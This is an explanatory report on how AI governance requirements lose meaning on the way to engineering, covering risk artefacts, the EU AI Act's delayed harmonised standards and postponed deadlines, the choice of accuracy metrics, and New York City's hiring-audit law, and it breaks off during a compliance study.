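# Why AI governance requirements get lost on the way to engineering

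## The documents that regulators, governance teams and engineers use

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and internal rules that direct how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it is text, such as statutes, frameworks and company policies. To have any effect, the text has to change what software does, such as which records it can open or what must happen before it sends money. Engineers make those changes, but they seldom work directly from the statute. They use specifications, diagrams, tests and tickets. Somebody has to rewrite the rule for these documents, usually in several steps, and part of the meaning can be lost at each. The translation gap is this loss of meaning between a governance requirement and what engineers build, test and monitor. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) object in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that the word "gap" hides how people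 rework their principles while they build.

The difficulty predates AI law. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of research on software and regulation in which 255 studies report some challenge. The challenges reported in 96 of those studies include abstract regulations, which engineers can be unable to use as software requirements.

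### Three groups and their artefacts

An artefact is a document, file or record that a group works from, such as a policy, diagram, test or log. Regulators, governance teams and engineers each mostly read their own kind of artefact.

Regulators, who here include legislators as well as enforcement authorities, answer to the public for whether the rules protect people. They produce laws and guidance. In Europe they also rely on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of conformity once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal. Most of what regulators read about a particular system is either material its maker prepared for them or a report that something went wrong.

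An organisation's governance team is made up of the lawyers, privacy officers and risk managers who turn law and policy into internal rules and check that their colleagues follow them. They answer to management for the organisation's conduct. They read laws and risk taxonomies, which are lists, sorted by type, of the harms or failures an AI system may cause, and they write policies and impact assessments. They also keep a risk register. *AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board that does not state the Board's official position, describes the register as a central record of each risk with its owner, evaluation, thresholds and mitigations.

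Engineers are responsible for whether the system works. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) lists three habits that their managers have long relied on: the team that owns a component owns its risk, incidents escalate by severity, and test coverage gives assurance. These habits suit software that behaves the same way each time, but they suit agents much less well. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools over several steps, so it may not decide which data to use until it is partway through a task. Iyer reasoned from a model of team structures and did not observe any teams, so this is a prediction about where the habits should fail.

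An experiment by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues shows how little a legal reader may learn from engineers' own files. Their tool, TERE4AI, searches a system's documentation for 44 facts that help to decide its risk level under the European Union's AI Act. It found no value for 38 of the 44 for a résumé-ranking tool, and none for 39 for a medical imaging tool. Some of these omissions are to be expected, because README files rarely state that software does not do something the Act prohibits, and two open-source projects do not represent the industry. Still, a regulator with the same files would have had to guess at the tools' risk levels.

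### One leaked address in seven artefacts

Suppose an online shop's customer-service assistant gives one customer another customer's home address. Iyer recounts a similar incident from March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of other users' chats, along with payment details of about 1.2% of subscribers to its paid Plus plan.

The table follows the risk from a general list to the record of a particular failure. The first row quotes a taxonomy from researchers at MIT, as worded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The other rows are illustrative.

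| Artefact | The leaked address in it | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy entry | "AI systems that memorize and leak sensitive personal data or infer private info" | A name for the harm |
| Policy sentence | Our AI products must not disclose one customer's personal data to another | A prohibition that binds one organisation |
| Requirement | The assistant discloses another customer's address in no more than one conversation per million; the head of customer support owns this figure | A particular system, a threshold, an owner |
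| Access design | The lookup service takes the customer's identity from the login session and ignores whatever the user types about it | A place in the system |
| Test | 2,000 representative conversations on the release version: no leak | A result, for one version on one date |
| Runtime indicator | Number of replies with an address that does not match the logged-in customer's record; a single one alerts the engineer on duty | Measurement in real use, and someone who must react |
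| Incident ticket | Time, conversation, customers affected, lookup service off at 14:10, cause, reports sent | What actually happened, and what people did about it |

A taxonomy names the harm and places it among others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. IBM's *Exposing personal information risk for AI* explains a little more about causes. Personal data can enter a model through its training data, fine-tuning or the prompt, and come out in an answer. A governance team can use lists like these to check that it has not overlooked a kind of harm, but they don't specify how often the shop's assistant is allowed to leak an address or who is responsible for preventing leaks.

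The policy sentence doesn't settle that either, since it has to fit everything the shop sells. A requirement states what a particular system must do, precisely enough for someone to check. Whoever writes one has to make decisions that nobody further up has made. The most awkward is choosing the threshold, and the next is choosing the owner. A control is a technical or organisational measure for meeting a requirement, and evidence is a record showing that the control exists, that it ran, and with what result. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) recommends specifying an accountable owner for every control and the evidence it will produce. Koch keeps controls and evidence separate from the governance objective because an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while the agent it has deployed still lacks meaningful controls at runtime.

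Software can now do part of the drafting. TERE4AI produced 126 requirements from the AI Act for the résumé-ranking tool and 124 for the imaging tool. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37, and the majority found nearly all of them correct, complete, clear and specific to the system. This suggests that the requirements follow the wording of the law well, but the raters were academics, and nobody asked engineers to build anything from the sample.

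The access design specifies where in the system the rule is enforced. A system's architecture is its division into parts, with the permissions and connections between them. The EDPB report has a similar worked example, in which a kitchen-equipment company's chatbot can read customer records. The chatbot looks up records while it answers and runs on a language model with extra training on company data, so an address could leak by two routes. Making the lookup service rely only on the login session closes the first route but not the second, because an address that the model memorised in training never passes through the lookup service. The policy sentence doesn't mention these routes, so a governance team that has never seen the diagram has no reason to ask about the second. Engineers tend to reuse designs of this sort. An architectural pattern is a reusable design for a recurring problem,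 such as an approval gate before irreversible actions.

Then comes the test suite, the set of checks that engineers run on a system before release. Say they run 2,000 trial conversations, independent of each other and representative of real traffic, and see no leak. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

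(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/2,000 = 0.15%

(The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) The clean result is therefore compatible with up to 1,500 leaks in a million conversations. The true figure may be far lower, even zero, but a test of this size cannot establish that. An assistant that leaks 500 times in a million would pass it more than a third of the time. The engineers would need about three million clean trials to support the table's one-in-a-million threshold by testing alone. Otherwise they need an argument from the design, which is one more reason for the people who set the threshold to look at the diagram. The bound holds only for conversations like those in the trials. It does not cover deliberate attempts to trick the assistant, which engineers test for separately.

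No taxonomy specifies whether 0.15% is acceptable, and the general frameworks deliberately leave the question open. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no guidelines exist.

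The EDPB report shows how that might look for the kitchen-equipment chatbot. The fictional company accepts a risk of re-identifying people only if it is below 1%, and inaccurate datasets only up to an error rate of 5%. It sets no number for unauthorised exposure of personal data, a risk it calls "not acceptable". The leaked address falls under this last criterion, and no finite number of trials can demonstrate a rate of zero. With invented scores, a data breach gets a probability of 2.14 out of 4, which counts as low. Its average severity of 2.27 would count as limited, but the scoring rule uses the highest score on certain criteria, so the severity becomes "significant" and the overall risk "high". After all the mitigations the risk is still "medium", which the company does not accept either. A rating like "medium" is harder for an engineer to test against than a threshold of 1%.

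After release, engineers measure runtime indicators, which are quantities that signal a risk or a broken rule while the system is in use. The usual indicators, such as error rate and response time, miss this risk because a reply with the wrong address causes no error and arrives on time. Somebody has to build the comparison in the table and be on duty when it raises an alert. That alert starts incident response, the procedure for detecting, containing, investigating and reporting a failure. The resulting ticket may be the first artefact in the chain to reach all three groups, because the engineers write it, the governance team needs it, and the regulator may be entitled to a report.

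### Six explanations for the loss

The discussion's explanations for why people lose the rule at any of these steps come from *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (Schiff, Rakova, Ayesh and colleagues, 2021). An earlier version, *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020), had five explanations and did not include incentives; the 2021 article has six. Both are about the ethical principles that companies had published by then, when the EU had no AI law. The 2021 article reviews other people's research and contains no new data on which explanation matters most, and it describes the six as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They are therefore hypotheses, but they are useful because they predict different things about what a failure should look like to people inside the organization.

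Misaligned incentives are the most familiar explanation. In the harsh version, companies publish principles to protect their reputation and push the responsibility onto designers. In the milder version, nobody is cynical, but profit and legal risk outweigh everything else and the firm never builds the processes it would need. Schiff and colleagues lean towards a charitable reading, in which a company is a set of competing coalitions with mixed motives. Incentives explain a case only if people knew what the rule required and could build it, but valued something else more. For example, a manager might understand the arithmetic above and still release the assistant to keep a launch date.

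The second hypothesis is that requirements get lost because AI's impacts are complex. Engineers tend to look at the physical harm a single product might do, and research on responsible AI has concentrated on bias and transparency. But many harms build up slowly from many systems at once. In such a case, every check would pass because none would cover the harm. The leaked address doesn't fit this hypothesis well, because that harm was very narrow and obvious.

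Requirements also get lost between disciplines. An engineer who reads "fairness" in a policy picks a plausible metric and applies it, and may never consider how a judge will use the resulting score. Social scientists have the opposite problem, because their accounts of justice are too broad to implement. When requirements get lost this way, both sides have done competent work but meant different things by the same word. For instance, a lawyer might count any hint of where a customer lives as a leak, while the test checks only for an exact match with the address in the database.

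Scattered responsibility, which Schiff and colleagues call the problem of many hands, is easy to confuse with poor knowledge management. When responsibility is scattered, engineers assume that executives or compliance staff will deal with the wider consequences, while the ethicists sit on an advisory board without a real say. Somebody sees the problem, but nobody with the authority to act regards it as theirs. In a failure of knowledge management, the person in charge would have acted but never had the information. An organisation has to create knowledge about risks, store it, get it to the right team in a form the team can use, and apply it. If the development process only lets people flag bugs, they don't raise other questions. A privacy officer's memo about memorised addresses, kept in a folder that the testers never open, is also a failure of knowledge management.

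The last hypothesis is that best practice is hard to identify because there are too many methods. Schiff and colleagues point to a 2019 review by Morley and others that found 106 tools and methodologies for responsible AI. Many lacked enough instructions to apply them, and few had been tested much. The number has kept growing. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) lists use-case cards, documentation templates, audit procedures and more, each for one piece of compliance. If this hypothesis holds, the people in the case wanted to do the work properly and looked for a method, but had little basis for choosing the one they did.

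## The EU AI Act and its late technical standards

An engineer choosing among a hundred compliance methods could use an official answer about which one is good enough. Under the European Union's AI Act, legislators set the results that an AI system must achieve, and a committee of experts provides that answer by writing technical standards that describe how to achieve them. The committee fell well behind. On 2 August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin, it had finished the first standard and was still working on the others. Legislators had by then postponed the duties to 2027 and 2028.

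### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

The Act's technical duties apply to high-risk systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a product's safety component, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU safety law, as an MRI scanner does. Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system, the procedures and records an organisation uses to make sure it does all this consistently.

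These articles are deliberately short on detail. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the EU's tradition of product-safety law. Laws in this tradition set only "essential requirements" (the results to achieve or the risks to address) and leave the technical solutions to standards.

A standard begins when the European Commission, the EU's executive, issues a standardisation request naming the legal requirements the standard should cover. For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, accuracy, robustness and quality management. It sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission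 officials attend the meetings to keep the drafts in line with the Act, but do not write them.

The drafters use a controlled vocabulary, which Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, so an engineer who skims over the verbs may build the wrong things. The Z annex at the back of the standard maps the standard's contents to the articles of the law. Of all the documents in this procedure, it comes closest to translating between the lawyers' text and the engineers'. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. Bisconti and Galisai argue that it should be traceable clause by clause, because a vague mapping weakens the legal protection and invites litigation.

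The draft then goes to enquiry, which is a public consultation, and normally to a formal vote of the national standards bodies. A standard that passes has no special legal effect until the Commission confirms that it reflects the law accurately and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that believes the provider's system breaks the law has to prove it.

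The European Commission's 2025 request limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so a provider that follows a standard on logging is not presumed to meet the accuracy requirements. Standards are also voluntary. A provider can work directly from the Act's articles, but then it has to defend its own method, and the authority has to judge a method it may never have seen before.

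### Two missed deadlines and an emergency procedure

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the early dates. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The final text did not appear in the Official Journal until 12 July 2024, so for more than a year the drafters were working towards a law whose wording could change. After they missed the April deadline, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline as well.

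In 2024, JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Joint work might have been quicker, but international standards do not always fit the Act. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation. Its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in Article 17, so the Commission requested a new standard.

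On 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, as described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see each draft for final comments before the enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the draft would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. An engineer who points out during the enquiry that a clause is impossible to implement may therefore still find it in the first edition.

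The quality management standard, EN 18286, was further along. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that its enquiry ended in January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists it as published in July. The standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the presumption of conformity has applied since 14 October 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards.

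Most public information about the other drafts comes from the national standards bodies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) covered each of them on 10 July. On 21 October, European Parliament Research still described everything except EN 18286 as under development.

| Subject | Main article | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
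| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Data quality (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | With the Commission in July 2026; consultation expected in September |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2 in January 2026) | 15 | Confidential working draft in January 2026 |

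The draft on accuracy and robustness is the hardest to trace. Luxembourg's July list gives the number prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) to a draft on transparency, and neither that list nor the Danish one contains a general draft on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 seems to have split up the series and renumbered it. The Luxembourg list covers only major drafts, so the accuracy and robustness draft may have moved to a number that the list omits.

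### The duties move to 2027 and 2028

EU legislators responded to the delay with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 and the Council of member states on 29 June, according to a text from the Council of the EU (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with these documents.

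The duties for Annex III systems, such as a tool that ranks résumés, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as the MRI scanner, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

In the regulation's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a law, EU legislators explain how missing standards led to new dates. Without a standard, every provider has to invent its own proof that its system is good enough, and authorities in different countries may judge the same proof differently. The legislators concluded that this would raise costs too much to justify the original date. They also blamed member states' delays in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The recitals do not separate the two causes, so it is unclear whether late standards alone would have led to a postponement.

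Misaligned incentives, the first of Schiff and colleagues' explanations, are hard to rule out here because companies have experts on the committee, and some of those companies gain when duties start later. But the dates alone are not evidence that anyone delayed the work deliberately. A text that kept changing and a lack of agreed test methods would have slowed even a committee with no interest in delay.

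The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards and guidance the legislators want from the Commission are not ready in time. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to the Official Journal. If the other standards came out at the end of 2026 and the Commission reviewed them as quickly, providers of Annex III systems would have about eight months to build what the standards require. That timeline looks optimistic for data quality and bias, where the public consultation had not started in July.

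If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the duties start, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then to put off redesigns, including some that would make the system safer.

### Why procedures came before tests

EN 18286 is mostly about how a provider runs its organisation. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the table of contents and opening pages of the October 2025 draft. The draft has clauses on management responsibility, staff competence, documentation, suppliers, changes to systems and the reporting of serious incidents. The clause on verification and validation, the closest to an engineer's test suite, starts on page 32 of about 55, and the next starts on page 33. The draft has no separate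 clause on accuracy, robustness or logging.

The draft's introduction describes quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Even a company with a flawless quality management system therefore has to look elsewhere to find out what compliance means for its logs or error rates. An annex describes how EN 18286 relates to the other harmonised standards, but those were still drafts in October 2026.

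CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that harmonised standards "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". This is plausible for the parts of EN 18286 that cover roles and records. One clause deals with responsibilities and authorities, and a company that takes it seriously should have fewer of the decisions that nobody owns, which Schiff and colleagues attribute to scattered responsibility. But the person named as responsible for accuracy still needs to know how many wrong answers are too many. There is also no evidence yet that companies that follow EN 18286 build better systems, since the standard was less than five months old at the start of December 2026.

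The order in which the standards arrived probably depended largely on how much the drafters could borrow. Industry has long used general quality management standards such as ISO 9001, and two annexes of the draft map its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can also check that a procedure exists, and that people follow it, without settling how to measure an AI model.

A testing standard must also let independent laboratories repeat a test and get consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai describe several reasons why this is difficult with AI. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Its behaviour depends on data that the provider may not control, and a small shift in that data can cause a large drop in performance. The provider may also update the model soon after the test. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require measured properties,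 such as an error rate, to stay stable under controlled variation, rather than require identical outputs. Someone would still have to set a threshold for how much variation is acceptable.

### What "an appropriate level of accuracy" leaves open

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". To a machine-learning engineer, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The Commission's request uses the word to mean how well a system performs its intended task, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. The requirement can therefore easily be misread when it passes from one discipline to another, as Schiff and colleagues would expect.

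Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate the problem with software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 photographs, 100 show a melanoma. A model that always answers "no" is right about the 9,900 harmless moles, so it is 99% accurate but finds no cancer. A second model finds 90 of the melanomas and raises 495 false alarms, so it is right about 90 + 9,405 = 9,495 photographs and is 94.95% accurate. A third model finds 70 melanomas and raises 95 false alarms.

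| | Always "no" | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct answers among all answers | **99%** | 94.95% | 98.75% |
| Recall: melanomas found among all melanomas | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Precision: real melanomas among all alarms | no alarms | 15.4% | 42.4% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of recall and the share of harmless moles cleared | 50% | **92.5%** | 84.5% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0 | 0.26 | **0.53** |

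The winner is different under accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1. All three are standard metrics that an engineer could defend, although accuracy would be hard to justify here.

The metrics disagree because they weigh the two kinds of error differently. A provider can make the weighing explicit with a factor U, the number of false alarms that it considers as bad as one missed melanoma. The total harm is then U times the missed melanomas plus the false alarms:

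- always "no": 100U
- second model: 10U + 495
- third model: 30U + 95

The model that always answers "no" does the least harm when U is below about 1.4, the third model when U is between there and 20, and the second model when U is above 20. A dermatologist can describe what a late diagnosis does to a patient and what a needless referral costs, but no experiment will determine the value of U. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using such a factor is ethically controversial, because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

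An engineer who picks an ordinary metric also chooses a weighting, perhaps without noticing. Accuracy weights a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, so U is 1. Balanced accuracy gives a U of 99 in this example, only because the photographs contain 99 harmless moles for every melanoma.

Balancing several metrics is also a value judgement. If a provider merges recall and precision into one score, such as F1, outsiders cannot easily see which errors the score allows. A provider that reports them separately has to set a minimum for each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues prefer separate figures because they are easier to inspect, but they point out that setting the minimums still requires a value judgement.

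Then the provider has to choose the test data. If half of the photographs showed a melanoma, as they might in a collection put together for research, the second model's precision would rise from 15% to about 95%, even though it would be no better at telling melanomas from harmless moles. Averages can also hide poor performance on a group of patients. If 10 of the 100 melanomas are on dark skin and the second model misses 5 of them, its recall for these patients is 50%, while its overall recall is still 90%. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend to use a system. But test data that represents every combination of sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis would have to be very large, so in practice somebody decides which groups to check properly.

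The last choice is the threshold for release. Suppose the provider wants a recall of at least 85%. The second model found 90 of 100 melanomas, a recall of 90%, but with so few positive cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 82% to 95%. The model passes if the measured recall has to reach the threshold, but fails if the lower end of the interval has to. The Act sets no minimum recall and has no rule about which of these figures must meet the threshold.

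The Act requires providers to name their metrics in the technical documentation, justify them and state the expected accuracy. This could work well if authorities read the justifications critically, though an outsider with limited access to the system will often find them hard to check. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend that providers also record the value judgement behind each metric and how they encoded it. Their article is a legal and technical analysis and does not measure what providers do, so it is unclear how many already keep such a record.

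Legislators never chose the missing number, so it was not lost on the way from the law to the engineers. Standards are unlikely to supply it either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the future standard on accuracy to cover how to select and measure metrics and what to document, and to leave the acceptable level to providers and eventually to the authorities. The draft standard on risk management also requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Legislators leave the decision to the standard's drafters, the drafters leave it to the company, and inside the company it may well end up with whoever writes the test. This is the scattered responsibility that Schiff and colleagues describe, spread over several institutions.

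### Generic or sector-specific standards

There are good reasons to keep the rules general. The AI Act covers exam grading and machinery, and no single error rate would suit both. General wording can also apply to new technology. The Act does not define "agent", but Nannini and colleagues show that agents meet every element of its definition of an AI system, so legislators did not have to amend the law when companies began selling agents. General standards also let companies in different industries share a vocabulary and testing tools.

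Critics reply that a standard general enough to fit every system may give engineers very little to act on. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make this argument about robustness in *Lost in Vagueness*. Robustness roughly means that a system keeps performing well when its inputs change. To test it, someone must first decide which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. A video filter for children should let through almost nothing harmful, even if it blocks many innocent videos, and a shop may accept false alerts from a system that detects shoplifters. A self-driving car has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool its cameras, but such attacks may not matter for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that the planned general standards leave providers too much to interpret and too much room for arbitrary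 choices.

They and Bisconti and Galisai both propose layered standards. A general standard would define the terms and families of tests, and a sector standard would select from them and add limits. A sector standard for medical software, for example, might set the minimum recall at a given frequency of the disease. In the melanoma example, the engineers would then not have to choose between the second and third models on their own.

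The idea is sensible, but it assumes that a committee would be willing to choose the number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt it would, because standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and many fields have no scientific consensus about acceptable error rates. They expect little help even from the documents JTC 21 is preparing for particular tasks, such as computer vision. Sector standards seem most promising where a profession already uses thresholds, as medicine often does.

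Specific standards also take more work and go out of date faster. JTC 21 needed emergency measures to finish even the general ones. General standards can also lag behind research. Nannini and colleagues note that recent research on attacks against agents came too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard. A list of particular attacks to test against would need revision far more often.

If a sector standard fixed how many false alarms are worth one missed cancer, a committee would make that choice instead of a company. A company's choice is usually no more public than a committee's, but it binds only that company. JTC 21's working drafts are confidential until the enquiry, and the committee's lack of transparency led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission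 to ensure that the development of the AI standards becomes more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request sector standards "without undue delay" for products that fall under both the AI Act and other EU product law. These standards are to build on the general standards in the Official Journal, so for most subjects the drafters will have to wait for JTC 21. For machinery, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on the general ones.

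## New York City's hiring law, which named its own test

New York City put the formula for testing hiring software in its rules, whereas EU legislators left the choice of metric to technical standards that are still mostly unfinished. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that screen applicants with an automated tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and to publish the results. An engineer could implement the calculation in an afternoon. Yet researchers found few published audits in the first months, and this law did not require employers with bad results to change anything.

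The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces it, then held two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The software must also substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion. The law covers screening as well as the final decision. A tool that ranks résumés to decide who gets an interview can therefore need an audit, but one that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply does not, because those people haven't applied yet.

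"Substantially assist" is vague, so the department defined it in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Suppose two companies lease the same ranking software. One gives the software's score half the weight and splits the rest equally between a work sample and a cover letter. The other gives each of the three a third. Only the first company needs an audit, as long as the second never uses the score to overrule other conclusions. The vendor's engineers could not tell from the code which company needs an audit, because that depends on how each company uses the score.

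Before using the tool, an employer that meets one of these tests must post a summary of a bias audit from the past year on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications it assesses. The employer doesn't have to offer an alternative process, but if it does, the notice must explain how to request it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

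### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate

If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 150 of 500 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, so the tool selects women at three quarters of the men's rate.

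The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations of these with sex. In the department's examples, this gives 23 ratios for one tool (2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations), and some of the groups are tiny. One example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, two of whom score above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. If a third had scored above the median, the ratio would be 1.00. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four women are 2.4% of the 168 applicants.

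Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audited ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 200, and 150 of those are men, the real selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33.

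Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason. They collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found that auditors had not even applied the formula consistently. A ratio above 1 is impossible under the city's definition, but 54% of the audits contained at least one. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate.

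Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose sex or race was unknown, and the rules leave such people out of the ratios. Suppose the tool that selected 400 men and 150 women also assessed 100 people of unknown sex who were in fact all women. If it rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 150 out of 600, or 25%, and their ratio would drop to about 0.63. If it selected them all, the women's rate would be about 42%, higher than the men's. Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

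An auditor may also use test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and the department has set no requirements for what test data should look like. Some audits used applicant scores from a random number generator, and it's hard to see what anyone could learn about a hiring tool from the resulting ratios.

### No ratio counts as a failure

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The women's ratio of 0.75 would fall below that threshold. The city's rules use the federal calculation but set no minimum ratio. In one of the department's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women get a ratio of 0.33. The example describes no consequence for the employer.

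The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but the department doesn't enforce them. It passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Engineers therefore get a precise measurement but no requirement for what the system must achieve. They could raise the women's ratio from 0.75 to 0.8 by having the tool select ten more women or 25 fewer men, though selecting fewer men would help no woman. The ratio doesn't show which change is right, or whether the gap comes from the training data, one particular input or real differences in qualifications. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also leave the auditor, or a standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm,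 what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The engineers who can change the model may never see the number anyway. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, and the FAQ makes the employer responsible for the audit, even though it usually can't change the model itself. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, and some do, but if it retrains the model a week later, the rules don't require a new audit until the year is up.

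The law also has no incident procedure. In the earlier example, the shop's engineer on duty had to react to a single leaked address. When an audit shows a ratio of 0.33, this law doesn't require anyone to investigate the cause, switch the tool off or contact the applicants it rejected.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024) ran the first large check on compliance a few months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance*, they trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the 391 employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

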